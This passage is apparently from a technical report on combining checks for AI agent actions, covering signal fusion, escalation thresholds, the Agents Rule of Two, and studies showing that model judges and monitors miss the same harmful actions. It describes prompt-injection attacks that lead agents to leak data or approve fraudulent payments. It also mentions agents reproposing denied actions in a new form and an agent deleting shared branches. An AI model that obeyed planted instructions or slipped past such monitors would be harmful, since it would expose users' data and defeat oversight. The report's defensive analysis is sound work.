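| A | 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 | 0.20 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21 |
| B | 0.60 ÷ 0.04 = 15 | 0.40 ÷ 0.96 = 0.42 |
| C | 0.50 ÷ 0.10 = 5 | 0.50 ÷ 0.90 = 0.56 |

Before the system reads any signal, the odds of harm are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. If A fires and the system hasn't read the others yet, the odds rise to 16 to 999, a probability of about 1.6%. If B also fires, they rise to 240 to 999, or 19%. If C fires too, they reach 1,200 to 999, or 55%. The probability is only slightly above half after all three signals fire because harmful actions are so rare.

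A signal that was never read is different from one that was read and did not fire. If the system has read B and C and neither fired, that is evidence that the action is safe, and the probability after A fires is only 0.4%. A system that records "no alarm" when a scanner has crashed would therefore understate the risk, in this case about fourfold.

The full calculation ranks every combination the system could meet:

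| Signals that fire | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.4 | 2 | 55% |
| A and B | 2.4 | 18 | 12% |
| A and C | 1.6 | 48 | 3.2% |
| B and C | 0.6 | 38 | 1.6% |
| A only | 1.6 | 432 | 0.4% |
| B only | 0.6 | 342 | 0.2% |
| C only | 0.4 | 911 | 0.04% |
| None | 0.4 | 8,200 | 0.005% |

A sensible rule escalates every row above some cutoff in this table. The "two of three" vote escalates the top four rows, so here it is consistent with the ordering by likelihood ratio. Using the ratios allows more choices of cutoff. Escalating only the top three rows catches 6.4 harmful actions instead of 7 and cuts the false alarms from 106 to 68.

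When one signal is much more reliable than the others, it can be stronger evidence of harm on its own than the other two together. Suppose A fired on only 0.1% of harmless actions. The probability of harm would then be 16% if A fired alone, but about 1.5% if B and C fired without A. A vote would escalate the second case and let the first proceed.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the points in a weighted score have a definite meaning. If one point doubles the odds of harm, A adds 4 points when it fires and subtracts 2.2 when it doesn't. B adds 3.9 or subtracts 1.3, and C adds 2.3 or subtracts 0.8. The base rate sets the starting score at about −10. If all three signals fire, the total rises to just above zero, the point at which harm is as likely as not. *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (2015) therefore describes the Chair-Varshney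 rule as a weighted counting rule. When all the detectors are equally good, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to an ordinary vote, as Thomopoulos and colleagues also found.

This approach requires knowing each detector's rates. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that these are not always available in practice, and proposes estimating them by comparing each detector with the combined verdict of the others. This is risky for an agent's checks, because a mistake that most of them share would be counted as the truth.

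How much a poor estimate matters depends on whether the signal fired. When a signal fires, its ratio depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, the easier of the two error rates to measure. Changing A's catch rate from 60% to 95% would only move this ratio from 12 to 19. When a signal stays silent, its ratio depends mostly on the miss rate, and the same change would move A's ratio from 0.42 to 0.05. A company with 20 labelled incidents can therefore put some trust in its alarms, but should be wary of treating silence as strong evidence that an action is safe.

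The base rate is often unknown as well. Thomopoulos and colleagues avoid needing it by setting a limit on the false-alarm rate and catching as much as possible within that limit. If the company in the example can tolerate 100 false alarms, it works down the table and stops after the third row, with 68 false alarms, because the fourth row would take the total past 100.

The assumption that signals are independent is the hardest to replace. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to correlated signals, using a correlation coefficient for every pair, triple and larger group. Ten signals would need more than a thousand coefficients for harmful actions alone, and no company has enough incidents to estimate them.

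A yes-or-no answer discards the difference between a faint suspicion and near certainty. Thomopoulos and colleagues calculated that, for their four sensors, combining the raw measurements gave slightly better detection than the vote on verdicts, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1.4%. A model reviewer could similarly report several levels of suspicion. Each level would get its own likelihood ratio, and the rest of the calculation would stay the same.

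### Bringing in the stakes

A 1.6% probability of harm is alarming for a bank transfer and trivial for a typing correction. Once the evidence has produced a probability, the stakes enter by multiplication. Escalation is worthwhile if

probability of harm × loss if harm occurs × reviewer's catch rate > cost of the review

The formula includes the catch rate because a review prevents a loss only if the reviewer notices the problem. Suppose A has fired, nobody has read B and C, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions. If the possible loss is $10,000, the left-hand side is about $79, so a review is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the possible loss is $100, the left-hand side is 79 cents, which pays for almost none of an employee's time.

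The value of a review is proportional to the reviewer's catch rate. In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. At those rates, reviewing the $10,000 action would be worth $21 with the testers and $140 with auto mode. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so their rate may not apply to someone with more to lose. Still, a company that assumes its reviewers catch everything will overestimate the value of escalation.

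By the same formula, escalation is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the review divided by the product of the loss and the catch rate. Suppose a review costs $5 and catches half of the harmful actions. For a $100 loss, the threshold is 10%, and only the top two rows of the table qualify, giving about 25 reviews for the 10,000 actions. For a $10,000 loss, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and every row with A or B in it qualifies, giving almost 900 reviews. The appropriate rule is therefore close to "both A and B" when little is at stake and "either A or B" when a lot is. A single voting rule for all actions will be too strict with some and too lenient with others.

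To begin with, the formula needs only an order-of-magnitude estimate of the loss for each category of action, say $100 for low stakes and $10,000 for high. It leaves out the damage done when a reviewer wrongly stops a legitimate action, and it assumes that a reviewer has time for the case.

Comparing the expected loss with the price of a review becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If an action could cost the company $1 million, even the bottom row of the table, where no signal fires, would justify a $24 review, because the expected loss is $50. That result depends on the 0.005% probability of harm, which in turn depends on how often harmful actions trigger none of the three signals. The company knows that rate less well than any other number in the calculation, and multiplying by $1 million magnifies any error in it.

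### Hard blocks before the score

A hard block takes effect before the system calculates any score, so reassuring evidence can't outweigh it. The company loses some legitimate actions but no longer has to estimate a tiny probability.

The case for hard blocks is strongest against deliberate attackers. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). A 5% miss rate would be tolerable for accidents, which don't adapt to get past a defence. But if an attacker can try 20 variations and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. The measured rate may also not hold against attacks that adapt to their target. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes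 research in which such attacks defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

More recent results are better. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation that it resists injection. His caution seems right, because the testers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model. The result shows that those attacks failed to transfer to newer models, but it is weaker evidence of how auto mode would hold up against an attacker who keeps adapting to it.

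Willison prefers mechanisms such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. The restriction doesn't depend on any model's judgement, so it still applies even if a planted instruction misleads the model.

A block can also apply to a combination of permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a software vulnerability on the internet and checks whether the company's AI training system is affected. The agent might have a legitimate reason to read the company's model weights and another to open web connections. Together, these permissions would let it leak the weights directly, so the proposed filter removes prohibited combinations before the agent starts.

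*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a narrower block that interferes less with ordinary work. The agent may read any file, and the system tracks what enters the agent's context. The system blocks an outgoing e-mail only if both untrusted input and sensitive data have entered that context. The paper reports five trials per set-up, which is enough to illustrate the mechanism but not to establish its reliability.

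Blocks like these work only if the rule has access to the relevant fact. *AgentTrust* gives the example of a command that uploads a file, which may be harmless or catastrophic depending on the file's contents. A rule that checks only the command's text can't distinguish the two cases. Blocking every upload would be safe but would also stop the payroll file, so the company needs an exception that allows that file to go to that address. The company can use the score to decide on the remaining uploads.

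### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, takes the idea of a prohibited combination and applies it to everything an agent does in a session. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
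- it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three within one session, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, its actions need human approval or another reliable form of validation.

Meta credits Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* and Willison's "lethal trifecta". *The Rule Of 2*, from the project behind the Chrome browser, limits programmers to at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison's trifecta is private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent with all three can trick it into sending the data out. Willison's version covers only data theft. Meta added changes of state, which brings in attacks that delete files or alter records.

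This is an "all three" rule, the kind that caught only 2.4 of the 10 harmful actions in the example. It makes more sense here because a theft requires all three properties, whereas A, B and C were imperfect signs of something already under way. Hostile text must reach the agent, the agent must have something worth stealing, and there must be a way to send it out. Removing any one of these stops the theft, however persuasive the text is.

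The support agent has all three, since it reads mail from strangers, opens customer records and sends replies. Meta goes through the options for a similar e-mail assistant. The company could restrict the agent to mail from trusted senders, but a support agent has to answer strangers. It could remove the agent's access to private data, but then the agent couldn't answer questions about orders. The practical choice is to let the agent write freely only to trusted recipients and have a person check any other message. This amounts to the rule that holds mail to a new address.

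Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the web and then gain access to internal systems once its outside communication is off. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) enforces the Rule of Two more strictly by making its properties "sticky", so they stay with a session after the agent loses the access that produced them. Stickiness makes sense for anything the agent has read, because the text remains in its context. Applying it to communication as well would rule out Meta's switch, even though an agent that can no longer send anything can't leak what it reads next. The paper describes stickiness as an approximation to tracking the information itself.

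Willison called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available for building secure agents, but he soon objected to Meta's diagram, which marked each pair of properties as "safe". He argued that an agent combining untrusted input with the power to change things can do damage even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that don't matter much, for instance in a tight sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on correctly deciding which systems are sensitive, and a company that considers only personal data will get that wrong.

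Other objections concern how to tell which properties are present. In a commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security practitioner points out that an inbox holds both spam and private correspondence, so it is both untrusted and sensitive. The practitioner also doubts Meta's suggestion that a coding agent could filter its sources by author, because most code changes are unsigned, and asks whether "state" includes an agent's long-term memory. If it doesn't, a planted instruction could remain there until a later session.

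Meta acknowledges that the rule addresses the worst consequences of prompt injection but not an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The agent that deleted shared branches after a vague request had read nothing hostile, so it would have complied with the rule. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning.

Counting by session has another gap when agents work together. Suppose one agent reads strangers' mail and saves a summary to a shared folder. A second agent, which can open customer records and send e-mail, then reads the summary. If the second agent treats the folder as trusted, neither agent has all three properties, yet an instruction planted in the mail can reach the second agent. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* therefore describes checks within a session as necessary but insufficient once agents share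 a workspace. The summary needs a record of its origin that doesn't depend on what the first agent wrote about it. In tests of *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which enforces rules across many agents, an unsupported claim about a source did not make the source trusted. Values that the system had observed itself stayed on record as later agents passed on and rewrote the material.

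## Finding out whether the checks fail together

The table of signal combinations treated A, B and C as independent, so its figures are wrong to the extent that the signals are not. A company can find out how often its own checks fail together by counting the cases they miss together and tracing what the checks have in common. This has become more urgent with the use of AI models as reviewers, because studies comparing AI models keep finding that they make many of the same mistakes.

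### Where independence enters the argument

Suppose the company has a set of fixed rules that misses 10% of harmful actions and a model reviewer that also misses 10%. The usual argument for having both is that together they miss only 1%. It rests on four premises:

1. The rules miss 10% of the harmful actions that the agent will actually propose.
2. The reviewer misses 10% of those actions.
3. Both checks examine every action, and either one can stop it.
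4. The reviewer's miss rate is still 10% on the actions that the rules have missed.

The first two premises fail if the actions in the company's tests are easier to spot than real ones. The third fails in Claude Code's auto mode, where the reviewer's second stage sees only what the first has flagged. The fourth premise, independence, is often the least plausible, because harmful actions that get past the rules aren't typical harmful actions. For example, the danger may depend on the contents of a file, which the reviewer may not see either.

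Without the fourth premise, a weaker formula still holds:

joint miss rate = first check's miss rate × second check's miss rate on the actions that the first one missed

Suppose the rules and the reviewer each miss 10% of the actions they should catch. Together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 5% if the reviewer misses half of what the rules missed. To measure that share, the company has to test the reviewer on actions the rules missed, and it usually has few of them.

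A score that assumes the signals are independent also overstates the risk when overlapping signals fire together. In the three-signal example, an action has a 1.6% probability of being harmful if A fires and 19% if A and B both fire. Suppose B only repeats A, because both look up the recipient in the same list of suspicious addresses. Once A has fired, B adds no information, so the probability stays at 1.6%. If C fires too, it rises to 7.4%, rather than the 55% that independence would give. Neither combination reaches the 10% threshold for reviewing a $100 loss, but a score that assumed independence would send both to a person. The same assumption understates the risk when signals are silent. If B is silent whenever A is, counting both makes an action look more than twice as safe as it is.

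### Why separately built checks still overlap

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable programs by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers wrote 27 versions from one specification without consulting each other, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

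Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), how this can happen even when the teams share nothing. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose that 80% of harmful actions are easy, so that any reviewer has a 2.5% chance of missing one, and the other 20% are hard, with a 40% chance. Each reviewer then misses 10% overall. Two separately built reviewers both miss an easy action 0.06% of the time and a hard one 16% of the time, which averages out at about 3.3%, more than three times the 1% that multiplication gives. In general,

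joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate from one action to another

The variance is never negative, so varying difficulty can only make matters worse for two checks of the same kind.

*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) shows that checks of different kinds can do better. Suppose the actions that are hard for the first check are easy for the second, and a different 20% are hard for the second. Each check still misses 10%, but both miss the same action only about 0.4% of the time, less than half the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The joint miss rate depends on whether the same actions are hard for both. This is a reason to pair a model reviewer with something that works differently, such as a fixed rule or a phone call.

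Reliability engineers use a simpler model for equipment. The *beta factor* is the share of a component's failures that come from a *common cause*, which is one fault, input or assumption that makes several components fail at once. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and the beta factor is 30%, the common cause makes both checks miss the same 3%. Each check also misses another 7% independently, and these misses coincide on about 0.5% of harmful actions, so 3.5% get through in total. A third check with the same weakness only lowers the total to 3.03%, and adding more can't bring it below 3%. At that point the company gains more from removing the common cause than from adding checks.

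Engineers at chemical plants check that safeguards are independent before multiplying their failure rates. In a method called layer of protection analysis, they credit a safeguard as an *independent protection layer* only if it passes three tests. It must be able to stop the accident by itself. It must work regardless of what started the accident and whether any other credited safeguard has failed. It must also be auditable, so that its claimed failure rate has a basis. A safeguard that fails a test can stay in place, but engineers leave it out of the calculation.

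In the customer-file case, a reviewer that relies on the stranger's e-mail to learn who is asking would fail the second test, because that e-mail starts the accident.

### Fixed rules and model judges on the same actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Yang tested the multiplication argument directly on checks for agent actions, using 1,119 actions labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". Yang measured misses on the 560 "block" actions and false alarms on the 379 "allow" actions, and left the "warn" actions out of both counts.

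One of the checks was the rule set from AgentTrust, the screening system whose risk levels came up earlier. Each of its 174 rules searches the text of the proposed action for a pattern. The other four checks were model judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), which received the action without a human description of it.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
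|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (Haiku and Opus) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one judge (Opus) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Opus missed 59 of the harmful actions. Haiku missed 29 of those 59, almost half, although it missed only about a tenth of all harmful actions. The rules missed 7 of the 59, or 12%, close to their miss rate on all harmful actions. So Haiku was much more likely than usual to miss an action that Opus had missed, but the rules were not.

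To compare sets of checks with different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent checks of the same quality would produce the measured joint rate. The answer is the number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*, "layer" being another word for a check:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the checks' miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of the product of their rates. For the two judges it is 10.5%, so the result is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or 1.3. The second judge therefore adds about a third of what an independent one would. For the rules and Opus, the typical rate is 11.9% and the result is 2.06. This pair did slightly better than two independent checks would, but with only seven joint misses, the difference could easily be chance.

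Complete overlap doesn't always give a score of exactly 1. For the two checks in the first section, with miss rates of 25% and 20%, complete overlap gives a joint miss rate of 20% and a score of 1.07, the minimum for that pair. When the checks are very unequal, the minimum approaches 2 and the score becomes meaningless. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to each result.

When only an outright block counted as a catch, the rules paired with any one judge scored higher (1.86 to 2.09) than any two judges paired together (1.22 to 1.44). All four judges together scored 1.65, so they were worth less than two independent checks. Yang later added a judge from another vendor, DeepSeek, but it barely helped. Its pairings with the other four judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, within the range of the earlier pairs of judges.

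New model versions changed the individual miss rates much more than the overlap in misses. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a repeat of the test. On the strict count, pairs of judges again scored well below 1.5, and the rules paired with a judge scored close to 2. A company that upgrades a reviewer shouldn't assume that the old miss rate still applies or that the upgrade will make the reviewer independent of the others.

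Yang couldn't determine why the judges' misses overlap. Shared difficulty, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, accounted for 32% to 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The rest might come from similar training, or from difficulty that the measure didn't capture.

Yang reports detecting no overlap between the rules and the judges, but this does not show that they are independent. Yang set a standard for declaring independence before collecting the new judges' answers, and no pair met it. Three of the four pairs had too few joint misses to meet it even if they were independent. The rules and Opus had seven joint misses, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%.

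The result also may not carry over to other companies. All three collections of actions come from AgentTrust, which Yang built, and its developers tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after testing on another. Yang also tried 598 risky shell scripts from another team, where every check missed most of the cases it judged. On those scripts, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The rules still overlapped less with a judge than the judges did with each other, but a company that multiplied the miss rates of the rules and a judge would have badly underestimated how often both missed the same script.

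### What another check adds

If only a block counts as a catch, all three Claude judges missed the same 32 actions. The company could add GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge or add the rules, and the better choice is whichever catches more of those 32 actions.

| Check added to the three Claude judges | Own miss rate | New coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 13 of 32 |
| Fixed rules | 13.9% | 28 of 32 |

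The rules have a higher miss rate than GPT-5.5, but they add more than twice as much new coverage because the Claude judges already catch most of what GPT-5.5 catches.

A check can also improve without making the whole set any better. AgentTrust's extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but Yang found that they added nothing beyond the ordinary rules when combined with any of the four possible trios of judges. On the collection where the extra rules made most of their new catches, all four judges had already caught every one of those actions. By contrast, a list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions, caught two or three that each trio had missed. A company therefore can't tell from a supplier's accuracy figure for a single product what that product would add to its existing checks.

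A check that fails independently of the others is still of little use if it misses too many harmful actions. The rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection about cloud accounts and automated software builds, which they weren't written for. Even if those misses were unrelated to the judges' misses, the rules would still let through about half of the harmful actions that a judge missed there.

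### Whether "review" counts as a catch

The judges could answer "review", which sends the action to a person, instead of "block". GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other check. Yang ran every analysis twice, counting "review" once as a catch and once as a miss, and five conclusions reversed between the two.

| Result | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
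|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, ordinary |
| Correlation between its misses and another judge's | 0.15 to 0.25, the weakest | At least 0.33, like the rest |
| Comparisons, on one collection, where rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Its new coverage as a fourth judge | 21 actions | 13 actions |
| Equivalent layers with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57, above the Claude pairs | 1.34 to 1.44, half the earlier advantage |

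Each time, counting "review" as a catch favoured the judge that answered "review" most often. On that count, GPT-5.5 also looked almost as useful an addition as the rules, which caught 22 of the cases that all three of the trio missed.

The right figure lies between the two columns and depends on how many of the 47 cases human reviewers correctly stop. GPT-5.5's effective miss rate is 5.6% if they stop half, and 8.7% if they stop only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. Nobody reviewed these cases in the study, and people may find the same actions hard to judge as the models do. A company comparing products should ask each supplier which verdicts count as catches, then calculate the miss rate using its own reviewers' catch rate.

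No attacker adapted to the checks during the study either. A score near 2 measures how often two checks fail together on a fixed set of actions, so the company can't rely on it against someone who looks for actions that both miss.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Panels larger than Yang's four judges have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items from each of three sets of reading questions. In two of the sets, a model had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had answers from 100 people, and the majority answer counted as correct.

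Kohli measured the correlation between the judges' errors, where 0 means that two judges err together no more often than chance and 1 means that they always do. On the main set it averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At this correlation, adding more judges could never raise it above 2.6. The other two sets gave 2.4 and 2.5.

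The nine-judge panel was right 72% of the time on the main set, whereas nine equally accurate judges voting independently would have been right 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8% on the main set and beat the panel on the other two. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so a unanimous verdict from model reviewers is much weaker evidence than it appears.

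Kohli tried several remedies. Changing the prompts made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by a statistical estimate of each judge's reliability, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to overlap, because a better formula can't restore information missing from the verdicts.

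Kohli's 2.2 effective votes and Yang's 1.65 multiplication-equivalent layers aren't directly comparable, because the first concerns the reliability of an average vote and the second concerns harmful actions that get past every check. Kohli's questions are also very different from agent actions, and most of the models in the study were at least a generation old when it appeared in May 2026.

Newer models still seem to have this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the same formula, the three together had only 1.4 effective votes. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled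 its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, because the small models made different mistakes. However, the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the items, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. As with Yang's rules, variety helps only if the extra checks are good enough.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of many more models, points to the same pattern. It examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and models with the same architecture did too in a second set of 349 models. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different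 companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models using a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for how good each model was. In one case, a Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

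A reviewer that resembles the acting agent may accept the agent's mistake because it would have made the same one. Claude Code and Codex both use a reviewer from the developer that made the agent. Neither Kim's group nor Goel's tested agents, so it is unknown how much the resemblance weakens such a reviewer. A company could measure this by testing two reviewers on the same agent's errors.

### Counting sources instead of votes

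If changing the model adds so little, the company could change what each reviewer reads. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tried this on an agent that proposes payments to suppliers. Four small models each checked the payment separately against three sources: the invoice e-mail, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's web portal. This made twelve checks, which Zanolini calls monitors. Some tests used attacks meant to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others used attacks meant to get a correct payment blocked.

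In a pilot, an attack reliably led some monitors to approve a fraud. Those monitors all read the same source, though they ran on different models. Wrong refusals came from monitors across the different sources. Zanolini concluded that a payment should go ahead if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources between them.

A vote count doesn't show whether approvals come from the same source or different ones. Four monitors read each source, so one false source can produce four wrong approvals, and a simple vote must require at least five to be safe against this. If an attack leaves a correct payment with only three approvals, one from each source, the vote blocks it even though three separate records support it, whereas the source rule lets it through.

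Zanolini then fixed the hypotheses before testing the rule on new payments and new attacks. The source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments and the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. Both let through 0.1% of frauds. The best vote-counting rule weighted each monitor by its past accuracy, much as the likelihood-ratio score does. A simple majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments.

However, the worst-case result for the twelve monitors was negative under the decision rule that Zanolini had fixed beforehand. Zanolini had predicted that no attack on correct payments would leave approvals from only one source, but one attack left only two monitors approving, and both read the invoice. A fraud with a false invoice could produce the same two approvals, so no rule based on the approvals alone can allow the correct payment and reject the fraud.

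A thirteenth check restored the guarantee for the attacks in the study. It was a fixed rule engine that compares the payment's fields with the supplier record and doesn't interpret any text. In the attack that broke the earlier set, the engine still approved the correct payment and so supplied the missing second source. With the engine added, the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 5.8%. The engine doesn't protect against errors in the supplier record.

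The payments were synthetic, and Zanolini designed the three sources to be independent. The source rule's advantage over voting also depends on having some monitors that attackers can mislead. On a sample of the same tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made no errors under either the source rule or a vote of two out of three. Requiring approval from all three sources blocked 31% of correct payments even with these models.

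Zanolini also concedes that payments may not need models. If all three sources were structured records, three rule engines could compare the fields. A model is useful when the check involves reading an e-mail or judging whether a request makes sense, as it does for the support agent's reviewer. The company could still apply the principle there by requiring that two records outside the requester's control support any action that releases a customer's file.

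### Listing the common causes

Dung and Mai, whose arithmetic about ten safeguards appeared in the first section, use a grid to compare seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. They look for conditions that would defeat several techniques at once. For instance, two training methods that learn from human ratings would both do worse where the raters are mistaken. The grid is based on argument rather than measurement, and it doesn't show how often each condition will arise. But it takes little work to make, and a company can draw one up for its own checks before it has any incidents to count.

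1. Give each check a row, and give the acting agent one as well, since a reviewer can share the agent's mistakes.
2. For each row, write down the model, the information it relies on, the vendor, the configuration it reads and the people who operate it.
3. Trace every entry back to its origin. Two records that draw on one upstream feed are one source, and two products may run on the same model under different names.
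4. Mark each entry that appears in more than one row. Suppose that it is wrong, unavailable or in an attacker's hands, and note which checks would then let a harmful action through.
5. If no check would be left for some high-stakes action, change one of them so that it no longer depends on the marked entry.

For the second step, a company should log the field that records which model replied, because the name in a settings file only shows which model was requested. Yang requested Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, that field was the only sign of the switch. A company that doesn't log it may believe that it has two different models when it has one.

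For the customer file, the grid might look like this:

| | Model | Information | Vendor | Configuration | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | X | Incoming mail, customer database | 1 | Task instructions | IT team |
| Rule that holds mail to new addresses | None | Customer database | 2 | List of exceptions | IT team |
| First model reviewer | X | Proposed e-mail, staff instructions | 1 | List of trusted recipients | IT team |
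| Second model reviewer | Y | Proposed e-mail, staff instructions | 3 | List of trusted recipients | IT team |
| Phone call to the customer | None | The customer, at the number in the database | 4 | Call script | Support staff |

The first reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, so it is worse than the second at catching the agent's mistakes. The second reviewer uses a different vendor's model, but both have the same information and list of trusted recipients, so one wrong entry in that list could mislead both. The IT team operates everything except the phone call, so one hurried change by the team could weaken three checks at once.

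Checks with no entry in common on the grid can still miss the same harmful actions because those actions are hard to detect. To find out whether they do, the company has to collect the harmful actions that one check missed and count how many the next one catches.

The least obvious common cause here is the customer database, which the rule uses to decide whether an address is new and the employee uses to find the phone number. The support agent can edit customer records, so both checks can fail together, even though they look like the two most independent in the grid. If a stranger's e-mail first leads the agent to change the customer's contact details, the outside address no longer counts as new and the call goes to the wrong person. The company can remove this cause by withdrawing the agent's permission to change contact details, or by having the rule and the employee ignore any detail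 that changed in the past month.

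## Sending cases to human reviewers without overloading them

The employee who phones the customer can learn something that no model reviewer can look up, but nobody can call about every message the agent sends. Each case a person reviews also leaves less time and attention for the next. The company therefore has to decide which actions a person reviews and what happens to the rest.

### The escalation ladder

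An *escalation ladder* is a fixed series of steps for handling an action, from letting it run to refusing it. The version below has six steps.

| Step | What brings an action here | Who decides | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow and log | Low stakes, no evidence that it is wrong | Fixed rule | It goes to model review |
| Model review | Moderate stakes, or doubt about what the user meant | Model reviewer | It doesn't run |
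| Deny and retry | The reviewer objects, but a safer route may exist | Model reviewer; the agent then proposes something else | The agent stops and reports |
| One human | High stakes, repeated denials, or a fact the system can't look up | An employee who knows the task | A deputy gets the case; after that, refusal |
| Specialist | The employee lacks the knowledge or the authority | Security, finance or legal staff | It stays on hold |
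| Block | The action is forbidden | Fixed rule | The block stands |

An action's category sets its starting step, and evidence signals move it up from there. An ordinary reply to a customer starts at model review. If the draft quotes another customer's order by mistake, the model rejects it and explains why, and the agent removes the order and tries again without involving anyone at the company. The stranger's request for a customer file starts with a human because the stakes are high. If the customer confirms by phone that a lawyer needs the file for a lawsuit, the employee may not know what the company is allowed to hand over, and passes the case to legal staff. An attempt to post the company's passwords is blocked immediately.

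Letting the agent retry limits the disruption from false alarms. Anthropic notes that even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem on long tasks if every false alarm ended the session, whereas with retries the agent only needs to make another attempt. The new attempt has to go through the same checks as the first, because an agent trained to finish its task may propose the same action in a different form.

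### Who decides that a person must look

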